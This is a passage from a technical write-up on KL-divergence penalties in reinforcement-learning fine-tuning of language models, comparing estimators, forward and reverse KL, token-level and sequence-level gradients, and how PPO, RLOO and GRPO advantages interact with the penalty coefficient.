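At β = 0.1, the forward-KL optimum scores 0.902 on the stated objective J, modestly below the maximum of 0.931. A policy that always gives the right answer, which is where training without a penalty would end, comes within 0.00001 of that maximum. In this toy case, omitting the penalty would therefore achieve a higher J than using k3 in the loss, provided the reward is exact.

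The other three combinations never reach a balance when training starts from this reference, and the wrong answer's probability goes to zero at every β. k1 in the loss contributes nothing on average, while k2 or k3 in the reward penalises the wrong answer more as it gets rarer. With k3 in the reward and β = 0.1, the policy would instead end up always wrong if the right answer's probability ever fell below about 3.6 percent, because the penalty on that answer would then outweigh the reward.

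### Why a different β doesn't repair it

In the example above, a correct penalty with β = 0.33 would produce the same policy as the forward-KL penalty with β = 0.1, but only for a prompt that the reference gets right half the time. The next table keeps the 0/1 reward and β = 0.1 and varies how often the reference is right.

| Right answers in the reference | Wrong answers, intended objective | Wrong answers, k3 in the loss | Reverse-KL β with the same result |
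|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0005% | 0.9% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.005% | 4.8% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.04% | 8.9% | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 10.0% | 0.11 |
| 0.0001% | 97.8% | 10.0% | 0.06 |

On most prompts, k3 in the loss holds the policy closer to the reference than the intended penalty would. On the hardest ones it does the opposite. Forward KL penalises the policy for dropping what the reference produces, so moving 90 percent of the probability to a one-in-a-million answer costs only about 2.3 in forward KL. The same move costs 12.1 in reverse KL, and at β = 0.1 that outweighs the reward. (In practice, the policy would almost never sample such an answer, so training could not find it under either penalty.)

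Graded rewards, such as those from a reward model, break the match even on a single prompt. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and equal reference probabilities. With k3 in the loss (forward KL) and β = 0.1, their probabilities converge to 90.6, 6.2 and 3.2 percent. Reverse KL with β = 0.21 gives the best response the same 90.6 percent, but the middle one gets 8.6 percent and the worst 0.8. Forward KL therefore leaves four times as much probability on the worst response and less on the middle one.

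### Tang and Munos's bandit experiments

Tang and Munos checked these end points on their 100-action bandit. They drew each action's reward from a standard normal distribution, started the policy at the reference, and updated it with the sum of a reward gradient and a KL gradient at a learning rate of 1. Every method used the same estimate of the reward gradient, with the average reward of the other samples as the baseline, so the methods differed only in the KL gradient. Most runs used four samples per update, and some used 16 or 64.

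The experiments measured KL(π‖π*), the distance to the intended optimum, as a fraction of its starting value. This is a good measure because β times that distance is exactly how far J falls short of its maximum. With the correct gradient, the distance fell and then levelled off, at a lower value when each update used more samples. The remaining distance was therefore due to sampling noise, which a constant learning rate never averages away. With k3 in the loss, the distance stayed at a higher plateau, and extra samples did not help in the same way. k1 in the loss didn't bring the policy closer to the optimum either.

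Tang and Munos computed the forward-KL optimum and measured the distance from k3's policy to it as well as to π*. As the sample size grew, the distance to the forward-KL optimum kept falling while the distance to π* levelled off, as the formula predicts. This ruled out the possibility that the error persists with more samples because k3's updates don't converge to any particular policy.

The experiment confirms the theory under its assumptions that each action has its own free weight and that training runs long enough to converge. A language model, however, shares its weights across all prompts, and its training usually stops well before convergence. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model at β = 0.001, the two penalties gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They attribute this similarity to the policy staying close to the reference.

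### Does forward KL preserve more answers?

A different end point is harmful only if it is worse, and some researchers prefer forward KL. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking", because a distribution fitted with it tends to settle on one peak of its target, and forward KL as "mass-covering", because the fitted distribution spreads over all the peaks. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a known weakness of training on verifiable rewards. The trained model is right more often on a single attempt, but its Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right, often stagnates or falls below the original model's. The paper argues that reverse KL makes the policy narrow faster, and that forward KL would keep training the policy on what the reference could already do.

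The method first samples several answers to each training prompt from the reference policy. On prompts that the reference nearly always gets right, it drops the reward and trains the policy to keep assigning high probability to correct answers sampled from the reference, using forward KL or a related divergence. On the remaining prompts, it uses the reward with no penalty.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries and tested on two query benchmarks, Bird (which matches its training data) and Spider, and on mathematics.

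| Model | Bird, one attempt | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics, average Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On Bird, the two divergences are practically tied, but forward KL does much better on tasks that the reward never covered. In another test, Li and colleagues built a model that answered in five styles and sampled it 32 times per question after training. Most outputs had collapsed into one style with reverse KL, while forward KL preserved much more of the variety.

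GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook intuition doesn't carry over. It comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target, such as a single bell curve for a target with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence, so what matters is whether the optimum itself has more than one peak. For the intended objective, the relative probability of any two responses at the optimum is

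log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

If two responses have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times more likely. Forward KL favours it much less, by about 200 to 1 if those are the only two responses. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the scale of the rewards and the reference probabilities. In one of their simulations, one peak had a reward of 0.75 and the other had a reward of 1 but a reference probability nearly seven times lower. The formula predicts that the optimum switches to the higher-reward peak when β drops below 0.132, and the trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

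Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group responses into strategies that training strengthens or weakens together. They prove that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty (a symmetric relative of KL) cannot stop one strategy from taking nearly all the probability once the reward gap divided by β is large enough. In the example with one right and one wrong answer, the right one takes 99 percent when that quotient reaches 4.6 under reverse KL and 49.5 under forward KL. Many runs use a β so small that the higher threshold makes little difference. At β = 0.001, the quotient is 1,000.

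Two responses with the same reward keep the ratio they had under the reference policy, whichever direction the KL penalty takes, because each optimum multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. With a 0/1 reward, forward KL therefore spreads probability no more evenly over the right answers than reverse KL does. At β = 0.1, forward KL mostly preserves wrong answers. *SAGE* (2026) objects that reverse KL neglects rare but correct solutions, but forward KL doesn't raise them relative to common correct ones either.

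If the optimum keeps the reference's mixture, something else must cause part of the collapse that experiments find. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, every run but one ended up outputting only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model preferred, but the formula rules out a policy that outputs only 2, so any run that ended there had missed the optimum. The likely cause is sampling noise, because when two answers earn the same reward, only the penalty keeps their ratio from drifting, and the penalty is weak when β is small.

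Their remedy changes the reward and works with either divergence. They choose a good answer z that the reference finds likely, and raise the reward of every other good answer y by β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)). At β = 0.01, an answer 15 times rarer than z under the reference needs a bonus of only 0.027 to become as likely as z at the reverse-KL optimum. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty merely opposes, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability.

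The results of Li and colleagues can still be right, but they don't isolate the effect of the KL's direction. Their reverse-KL baseline penalised the policy's own samples on the prompts it was learning from. Their forward-KL method used only correct samples from the reference, and only on prompts the model had already mastered. They note that this amounts to experience replay, in which a model keeps training on stored examples of earlier success. Replay is a good explanation for better performance on untrained tasks, since all prompts share the same weights and the optimum for one prompt doesn't constrain the policy on another.

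Direct comparisons in other papers give mixed results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that reverse KL worked better on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and suggests that forward KL kept the output too random for mathematics. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL did clearly better, but it tied the policy to a modified copy of itself instead of to a fixed reference. Lambert adds that supervised fine-tuning can make a model forget more than reinforcement learning does. Such fine-tuning minimises forward KL towards new training data, and covering that data preserves old abilities only if the data contains them.

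### Choosing forward KL and getting it by accident

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2025) allows forward KL as a deliberate choice. Someone who chooses it can also choose which samples to estimate it from, and the choice of samples matters more than one would expect from the shared formula.

In the earlier example with the policy at 0.99/0.01 and an even reference, k3 in the loss depended on a response that most groups of policy samples lack. The reference produces that response half the time, so only 0.4 percent of groups of eight reference samples lack it. Sampling from the reference leaves the expected gradient unchanged and cuts the single-sample standard deviation from 4.8 to 0.5, so k3 on policy samples would need over 90 times as many samples for the same precision. An implementer who wants forward KL for its coverage should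 therefore sample from the reference, as Li and colleagues do, and can store those samples before training begins.

The meaning of β also depends on the direction of the KL. With a 0/1 reward and forward KL, β is roughly the largest error rate that the penalty can sustain, so a practitioner who will accept 1% wrong answers has a reason to set β near 0.01. With reverse KL, the same value leaves essentially no wrong answers on a prompt that the reference policy answers correctly half the time. A team that tuned β for one direction and unknowingly trained with the other would misjudge its effect, even if the model scored well.

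## Penalising each token or the whole response

The calculations so far treated a response as one action. In practice a language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written (the prefix). The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum:

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_T

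Here T is the number of tokens and ρ_t is the log-ratio of token t given its prefix. The score function splits in the same way into s₁ + … + s_T, where s_t is ∇log π of token t given its prefix.

The KL divergence between whole responses equals the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over the prefixes the policy writes. A penalty on each token and a penalty on the whole response therefore have the same expected value. Their gradients differ because changing the probability of an early token changes which prefixes the policy reaches later.

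### The full gradient and the token-level gradient

The gradient of reverse KL is the average of the response's log-ratio times its score function, which is now a product of two sums:

E[(ρ₁ + … + ρ_T)(s₁ + … + s_T)]

Multiplying this out gives T² terms, and almost half of them average to zero. Take ρ₂s₅. Once the policy has written four tokens, ρ₂ is a constant, while s₅ averages to zero over the possible fifth tokens. The same argument removes every term in which the log-ratio comes before the score function, since a token cannot affect what precedes it. Dropping these terms removes noise without adding bias, and leaves the full gradient:

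E[Σ_t (ρ_t + ρ_{t+1} + … + ρ_T) s_t]

The token-level gradient keeps only each token's own log-ratio:

E[Σ_t ρ_t s_t]

In code, the two differ by one cumulative sum:

```
rho   = stop_gradient(logp - logp_ref)       # one log-ratio per token
later = rho.flip(-1).cumsum(-1).flip(-1)     # sum from token t to the end
full        = (later * logp).sum(-1)
token_level = (rho * logp).sum(-1)
```

We get the token-level gradient by differentiating each next-token divergence while holding the prefixes fixed. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore describes it as unbiased for the divergence at a given prefix but generally biased for the divergence of the whole sequence.

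### Where the match between k1 and k2 fails

The gradients of k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss match only if k2 squares the log-ratio of the whole response. Tang and Munos note that libraries such as TRL and Open Instruct instead define a KL loss for each token, and the sum of ½ρ_t² has the token-level gradient Σρ_t s_t.

Suppose a three-token response has log-ratios of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. The full gradient weights the three score functions by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Token-by-token k2 weights them by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, so on this sample it pushes the second token in the opposite direction from the full gradient.

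PPO usually gives each token its own k1 penalty as a reward and credits every token with the rewards that follow it, often through a learned estimate. Each token's update therefore includes the log-ratios of later tokens, and replacing k1 in the reward with a library's k2 loss removes them. The estimator alone doesn't determine whether the penalty is token-level, because k1 in the reward is token-level too if the code subtracts each token's k1 only from that token's advantage.

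Applying k3 token by token in the loss gives the gradient of forward KL between next-token distributions, but on prefixes sampled from the policy. The forward KL of whole responses would average over prefixes sampled from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the token-by-token loss doesn't give even a partial gradient of a sequence-level divergence. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) confirms the mismatch for distillation. Summing token divergences recovers a sequence-level KL when reverse KL is used with the student's samples or forward KL with the teacher's, but generally not when the pairings are swapped.

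The forward-KL optimum derived earlier still applies at each position, with R replaced by the expected final reward after each possible token. Penalising each token also makes k3's factor much smaller in magnitude. In the earlier 500-token example, it is −147 for the whole response but about −0.01 at a typical token.

### A two-token example

Suppose the first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5 under both the policy and the reference. After A, the policy and the reference have the same distribution over the second token. After B, the KL between their second-token distributions is 2 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). The KL of the whole response is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 nat.

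The first token's log-ratio is zero for either choice, so the token-level gradient on it is zero. In the full gradient, B carries the 2 nats that follow. The score function for B's logit is +0.5 when the sample is B and −0.5 when it is A, which gives

0.5 × 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.5.

The full penalty lowers the probability of B, while the token-level penalty doesn't change it. Both pull the second token back towards the reference. Without a reward, either gradient would eventually remove the divergence after B, and the two penalties would then have the same effect on the probability of B.

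A reward can keep that divergence in place. Suppose every response beginning with A earns 0.8. After B, one continuation earns 1 and all others earn nothing, and the reference writes the good continuation 13.5 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, both gradients train the policy to write it almost always, at a cost of 2 nats. They then settle on different first tokens:

| | Full gradient | Token-level gradient |
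|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 50% | 88% |
| Expected reward | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| KL of the response (nats) | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Objective J | 0.800 | 0.767 |

With the token-level gradient, the first token gets full credit for the higher reward after B but isn't penalised for the later divergence needed to get it. The odds of B end up too high by a factor of e², or about 7.4. In any two-token problem with freely adjustable probabilities, the error in the odds is the exponential of the difference in later KL.

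*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) shows that the full gradient equals a token-level gradient towards an altered reference, which favours tokens with little divergence after them. In the example, the altered reference gives B a probability of about 12 percent instead of 50. The paper calls this preference "future agreement bias", although it is a property of the exact gradient and isn't an estimation error. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds a similar dependence on later tokens when one student learns from several teachers. The sequence-level optimum multiplies each token's score by a sum over all its continuations, so normalising the scores one position at a time gives the wrong distribution.

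### Fidelity against noise

Distillation is a good test of the full gradient because the goal is to minimise the KL and the student starts far from the teacher. Tang and Munos distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one, using mathematics prompts and four responses per gradient estimate. Token-by-token k3 reduced the sequence KL only slightly. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and the full gradient reduced it faster still. Either dropping the earlier log-ratios or subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses as a baseline sped up the reduction further.

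The argument for the token-level gradient is based on variance. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume that every log-ratio and every token's score function is bounded. The token-level estimate then adds up T bounded products, so its variance grows at most in proportion to T². The sequence-level estimate multiplies two sums of T terms, so the upper bound on its variance grows as T⁴.

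These are worst-case limits, and actual noise may grow more slowly. If the log-ratios vary independently from token to token and a baseline removes their average, the standard deviation of the full gradient is about √(T/2) times that of the token-level gradient. For 1,000 tokens the factor is about 22, and matching the token-level precision would take roughly 500 times as many samples. The later log-ratios don't depend on the earlier tokens in this case, so the extra terms add only noise. They are useful only where an early choice changes how far the policy diverges later.

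Fu and colleagues tested the trade-off with a small network that learned to move a point along a line, towards the left in one task and the right in the other. They multiplied a log-ratio n steps ahead by γⁿ, so that γ = 0 gives the token-level gradient and γ = 1 the full one. Over three random seeds, the point consistently moved towards the targets with γ = 0. With γ = 1, the gradient was usually much noisier, and the point often drifted and settled in the wrong region. However, their formula subtracts no baseline, and Tang and Munos got some of their best results with one. The experiment is therefore evidence about the full gradient without a baseline more than about how well it could work with one.

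An intermediate value of γ is a possible compromise. In the two-token example, γ = 0.5 would give B's logit a gradient of 0.25. In a long response, γ = 0.99 would give substantial weight to roughly the next hundred tokens and little to those much further away.

When the policy stays close to the reference, the choice matters less. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the KL gradient into a token-level part and a part due to later tokens. For small deviations, the token-level part is proportional to the deviation, while the later part is at most proportional to its square, so the later part becomes relatively small as the deviation shrinks. They proved this for vectors added to a frozen model's last hidden states, at a fixed response length, not for trained weights. Their bound on the later part also adds up over all later tokens,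 so a tiny deviation per token gives less assurance that this part is small in a response of several thousand tokens.

Neither gradient guarantees good text. Fu and colleagues show a student model stuck in a repetition loop, where the teacher also assigns high probability to the repeated tokens. The log-ratios of those tokens are close to zero, so the token-level penalty hardly discourages them. The full gradient wouldn't necessarily help, because low divergence inside the loop reduces the penalty on the token that led into it.

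### Exact sums over the next token

Much of the noise in a sampled KL is avoidable. The policy and the reference model each compute a probability for every possible next token, so summing π log(π/π_ref) over the vocabulary gives the exact divergence at a given prefix. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) does this at every position of a sampled response and adds up the results. This technique, called Rao-Blackwellisation, replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known, which never increases the variance. The only remaining randomness comes from which prefixes the policy sampled.

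They measured the reduction in variance on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation of the KL estimate fell from 0.16 with k1 to 0.11 with the exact sum, around a mean of 6.76. This roughly halved the variance, as doubling the sample would. k3 on whole responses gave a mean of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute its high variance to rare negative reviews that were much more likely under the original model, and its error in the mean to numerical instability.

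Using the exact sum in a loss again leaves out each token's effect on the divergences at later positions. Automatic differentiation of the sum holds the prefixes fixed, which gives the token-level gradient with less noise. In the two-token example, B's first logit would still get a gradient of zero. The full gradient derived by Amini and colleagues adds a term that multiplies the exact divergence at each position by the score function of the prefix leading to it, and this term supplies the missing 0.5.

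They compared this estimate of the full gradient with the ordinary sampled one in training for positive sentiment. Across five runs of each, reward and KL varied much less with the exact sums. They then trained 18 models with each method at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1, and selected those that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The exact-sum method produced 76 percent of these, and 95 percent of those with a KL below 5. These results are encouraging, but they come from short reviews and a small model, so they don't show how much the method would reduce the noise over thousands of reasoning tokens, where more of it may come from the prefixes.

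### Top-k KL in EMA Policy Gradient

Computing the exact sum takes a lot of memory. A 1,000-token response with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens needs 150 million log-probabilities from each model, or about 600 megabytes at 32-bit precision. *EMA Policy Gradient* reduces the memory needed with a top-k KL. At each position, it computes the KL terms of the k most likely tokens exactly, then draws one token from the rest of the vocabulary to estimate the remainder. With k = 32, the stored part is thousands of times smaller.

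Splitting the vocabulary this way biases the gradient unless the code corrects for it. The score function averages to zero only over the whole vocabulary, so treating the two groups differently adds an unwanted term to the gradient, equal to the gradient of the top-k tokens' total probability. The paper corrects this by adding a term whose value is zero and whose gradient cancels the unwanted one. The corrected estimate has the right value and token-level gradient for any k.

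The paper argues for token-level KL in reasoning and agentic training, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. It also replaces the frozen reference with a moving average of the policy's past weights. In the main test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer questions with a search engine, and the table gives average accuracy over seven datasets.

| Training method | Accuracy |
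|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| WARP, sequence-level KL, moving reference | 10.6% |
| GRPO | 31.2% |
| GRPO, moving reference, k3 | 34.8% |
| GRPO, moving reference, top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| The same, with the uncorrected term kept as a regulariser | 42.5% |
| GRPO, moving reference, top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

*EMA Policy Gradient* takes WARP's poor result as support for token-level KL. But WARP is a separate training method, so the comparison changes more than whether the penalty applies to each token or the whole response. WARP also scored barely above the untrained model, which might be because β was unsuitable, since summing the KL over a long response makes the penalty much stronger at the same β. A better test would keep GRPO and the moving reference, add only the later log-ratios, and retune β.

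The comparison of k3 with top-k forward KL is more informative because both have forward-KL gradients at each token and both runs used a moving reference. The gain from 34.8 to 42.3 percent therefore mostly reflects a less noisy penalty. With reverse KL, top-k reached only 36.4 percent with the unbiased gradient, and did better on this task when the term that the correction removes was deliberately put back. That term biases the gradient and moves probability from the top-k tokens to the rest of the vocabulary, much as an entropy bonus would.

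Dropping the sampled remainder also barely lowered the average at k = 32, which was 42.2 percent for forward KL. Fu and colleagues found something similar in distillation. They took the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, rescaled both models' probabilities to sum to one over that set, and ignored the rest. On mathematics, this biased version averaged 41.7 percent, against 41.2 and 38.1 for two unbiased versions modelled on *EMA Policy Gradient*. The gap was wider when training alternated between mathematics and a household-task simulator, but Fu and colleagues caution against treating the results as a definitive ranking.

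### What happens to long responses

Suppose the policy diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats per token on average. The summed KL is then 1 nat for a response of 100 tokens and 10 nats for one of 1,000. If the reward includes this sum as a penalty with β = 0.05, a correct answer that earns a reward of 1 keeps 0.95 at 100 tokens and 0.5 at 1,000. At 10,000 tokens the summed KL is 100 nats, and even β = 0.01 would cancel the whole reward.

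This preference for short responses is part of the stated objective and acts through the later log-ratios. Wherever the policy could stop, the full gradient includes all the divergence that follows in the penalty for continuing. This is the same situation as the two-token example, with stopping as A and continuing as B.

In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models that check their own work, and separate writing a solution from deciding whether to accept it or try again. In a summed penalty, a solution contributes hundreds of log-ratios and a decision only one. They conclude that the penalty heavily restrains how the model writes solutions and leaves its decisions relatively free. This is true of the immediate penalty on each part, but under the full gradient a decision to try again is also penalised for the KL of the next attempt, which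 is 5 nats for 500 tokens at 0.01 nats each. Zhao and colleagues apply their analysis to GRPO as well as PPO, although the original GRPO puts the KL in the loss.

A token-by-token loss doesn't penalise the choice to continue a response, because each token's gradient leaves out the divergence at later tokens. Whether the loss is summed or averaged only changes each token's weight. GRPO's original formula averages over each response, so a token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of one in a 100-token response. GRPO averages the advantage term in the same way, so the balance between reward and penalty at each token doesn't change. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* points out that dividing by each response's length gives a length-weighted divergence, which is generally not a rescaled sequence KL. Fu and colleagues instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which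 gives every token the same weight and long responses more weight overall.

Moving the per-response average into the reward would create a different incentive, because the policy could lower its penalty by padding its answers. If a 100-token answer averages 0.01 nats per token, adding 100 tokens on which the policy and the reference agree exactly would halve its penalty.

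## How the penalty changes the advantages

A penalty in the reward passes through every step that turns rewards into advantages, while a penalty in the loss bypasses those steps. The common algorithms compute advantages differently, so the same β can have a mild effect in one and its full effect in another.

### Token rewards in PPO

PPO charges each token its own penalty and adds the reward for the whole response at the last token. With ρ_t again for the log-ratio of token t, the token rewards are

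u_t = −βρ_t before the last token, and u_T = R − βρ_T at the last token.

The return from token t is the sum u_t + … + u_T, which equals R − β(ρ_t + … + ρ_T). PPO's value network, usually called the critic, reads the prefix and predicts this return. Write V_t for its prediction just before token t. Most implementations then combine rewards and predictions by generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

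d_t = u_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

A_t = d_t + γλd_{t+1} + (γλ)²d_{t+2} + …

The critic's prediction after the last token is zero. Each d_t measures how much the estimated return changed when token t was generated. The discount γ shrinks later rewards, and λ sets how much the advantage relies on actual rewards instead of the critic's predictions. When γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and A_t is the return minus V_t. When λ = 0, A_t equals d_t.

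In this example, a correct three-token response has log-ratios of 0.5, 0 and 1.0 and receives a final reward of 1. β is 0.1, γ and λ are both 1, and the critic predicts zero everywhere.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token reward, KL in the reward | −0.05 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Advantage, KL in the reward | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Advantage, KL in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total factor with token-by-token k2 in the loss | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 |
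| Total factor with token-by-token k3 in the loss | 0.96 | 1 | 0.94 |

With KL in the loss, every advantage is 1, and the penalty separately adds a multiple of each token's score function, which the last two rows include. The total multiple for the first token is 0.85 with KL in the reward and 0.95 with k2 in the loss. The difference of 0.1 is the penalty on the third token, which a token-by-token loss doesn't pass back to the first.

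### What the critic has to learn

When the KL penalty is in the reward, the critic must predict future KL as well as future reward. Lambert notes that PPO's critic traditionally predicts the return after the KL penalty is subtracted, and his example code builds the critic's training targets from rewards that include the penalty.

With KL in the reward, the critic's target changes as the policy moves away from the reference. At the first training step the two are equal, so every log-ratio is zero and the critic should predict no KL penalty. If the policy later diverges by 0.01 nats per token, the remaining KL in a 500-token response is 5 nats at the first token and almost zero at the last. At β = 0.05, this lowers the critic's target by 0.25 at the start of the response and by almost nothing at the end. If an adaptive controller like the one used by Ziegler and colleagues doubles β, the deduction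 doubles immediately, even though the policy hasn't changed. With KL in the loss, the critic predicts only the reward. Its target still changes as the policy improves, but changing β doesn't affect it directly.

How much do the critic's mistakes matter? Suppose its prediction before token t is too high by e_t. Substituting this into the GAE formula with γ = 1 shifts the advantage by

−e_t + (1 − λ)(e_{t+1} + λe_{t+2} + λ²e_{t+3} + …).

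The error e_t depends only on the prefix, so it acts as a baseline and cancels on average. The later errors depend on which token the policy chose at t, and they do not cancel. Critic error therefore adds only noise at λ = 1, while below 1 it can bias the gradient. (This and the next few results are derivations from the formula, not experimental findings.)

In the three-token example, suppose the critic has learned the reward perfectly but does not account for the KL penalty, so it predicts 1 at every position.

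| λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.95 | −0.14 | −0.095 | −0.1 |
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.1 |

At λ = 1, each token's advantage includes its own penalty and all later ones, which gives the full gradient of the previous section. At λ = 0, it includes only the token's own penalty, which gives the token-level gradient. For values between 0 and 1, a log-ratio n tokens ahead has weight λⁿ. At λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.36 after 20 tokens and 0.006 after 100, so in a long response most of the future penalty reaches an early token only if the critic has learned to predict it. Whether PPO with KL in the reward has the right gradient therefore depends on the critic when λ < 1.

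Discounting changes the balance between reward and penalty even when the critic is perfect. Suppose the first token of a 500-token response decides whether the answer is right, and a right answer earns 1 more reward than a wrong one. With γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks that token's credit to 0.0066, while its own log-ratio counts in full. At β = 0.1, an extra 0.07 nats on the first token would cancel the credit. Without discounting, it would take 10 nats. A penalty in the loss would outweigh a discounted reward in the same way. Lambert reports that RLHF for language models normally sets γ to 1 because it optimises the response as a whole.

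### Averages in place of a critic

Critic-free methods sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) adds up the log-ratios of each response, subtracts the penalty from its reward, and uses the average of the other responses as the baseline. Write k_i for the summed log-ratio of response i and C_i = R_i − βk_i for its combined reward. With G responses to a prompt,

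A_i = C_i − b_i, where b_i is the mean of C_j over the other G − 1 responses.

Every token of response i gets the same advantage. The three-token response above would have a combined reward of 0.85 at all three positions. That reward includes penalties on earlier tokens, which add noise but average to zero.

The penalty inside the baseline does no harm either. The policy samples the responses independently, so b_i is independent of y_i, and

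E[b_i ∇log π(y_i)] = E[b_i] · E[∇log π(y_i)] = 0.

What remains is E[(R − βk)∇log π], the exact gradient of J.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the response itself. Lambert shows that this equals the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. With KL in the reward, this factor shrinks the reward and the penalty together, so it changes only the step size. With KL in the loss, it shrinks only the reward, so the penalty acts as if its coefficient were βG/(G − 1) instead of β. This effective coefficient is less than 2 percent above β in groups of 64, 14 percent above it in groups of eight, and double it in groups of two.

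### Whether the penalty adds noise

*ARES* (2025), which trains multimodal models to adjust how long they reason, makes a case for the loss on grounds of variance. It compares mean-centred advantages with and without the penalty and finds that moving the KL into the reward changes their variance by

(1 − 1/G)(β²Var(k) − 2βCov(R, k)).

When reward and KL are nearly uncorrelated, which the paper describes as common in practice, the penalty increases the variance and makes the advantages noisier. The derivation is correct, but the increase is often small. For example, if the policy gets a prompt right half the time, the reward variance is 0.25. With β = 0.01 and a log-ratio standard deviation of 10, the penalty adds 0.01.

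The assumption also fails at the intended optimum, where R − βk is the same for every response. The combined reward has no variance there, while R alone still varies. Near the optimum, putting the KL in the reward therefore makes the advantages less noisy.

Lower variance in the advantage is a weak reason to put the KL penalty in the loss, because the variance of the update can differ from that of the advantage. A separate KL term has noise of its own, even if, as *ARES* argues, it doesn't inherit the noise in the advantage. Applying k2 to whole responses in the loss gives each sample the same penalty as k1 in the reward, but without the baseline on the KL that would normally reduce noise.

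### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's division by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, affects the penalty even when the KL is in the loss, because it changes the size of the reward term that the penalty has to balance. For one group, the update follows

(1/σ)∇E[R] − β∇KL, which points the same way as ∇E[R] − βσ∇KL.

The effective coefficient is βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the answers is correct, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.33 when one in eight is. DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04 therefore acts like 0.02 in the first case and 0.013 in the second. Optimisers such as Adam largely undo changes in the gradient's overall size, but they cannot restore the balance between the reward and penalty terms because they rescale both together.

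*Plan-R1* (2025) trains a trajectory planner as a language model, with rewards between 0 and 1, so σ is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. A β tuned with the division is set for these larger advantages, and the paper notes that removing the division without changing β lets the KL term dominate and holds back learning. It still removes the division, because unsafe groups had more varied rewards and the division gave them less weight, and it restores the balance with a fixed scaling constant. Lowering β would also restore the balance. Going by the two groups above, a run that used a β of 0.04 with the division would need between about 0.013 and 0.02 without it.

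The formula βσ gives the effective coefficient for a single group. Over many groups, the effective coefficient varies less than σ does, because tied groups, in which every response gets the same reward, contribute no reward term. For a policy with pass rate p, averaging over groups multiplies the reward gradient by E[σ]/(p(1 − p)), where σ is the sampled value and counts as zero in a tied group. This gives the following average coefficients.

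| Pass rate | Groups of eight | Groups of 64 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.54β | 0.50β | 0.50β |
| 12.5% | 0.44β | 0.34β | 0.33β |
| 1% or 99% | 0.38β | 0.15β | 0.10β |

With groups of eight, the coefficient is at least 0.38β (β/√7) on every prompt, but with groups of 64 it can fall to 0.13β. Raising the group size to get better baselines therefore also weakens the penalty on the easiest and hardest prompts.

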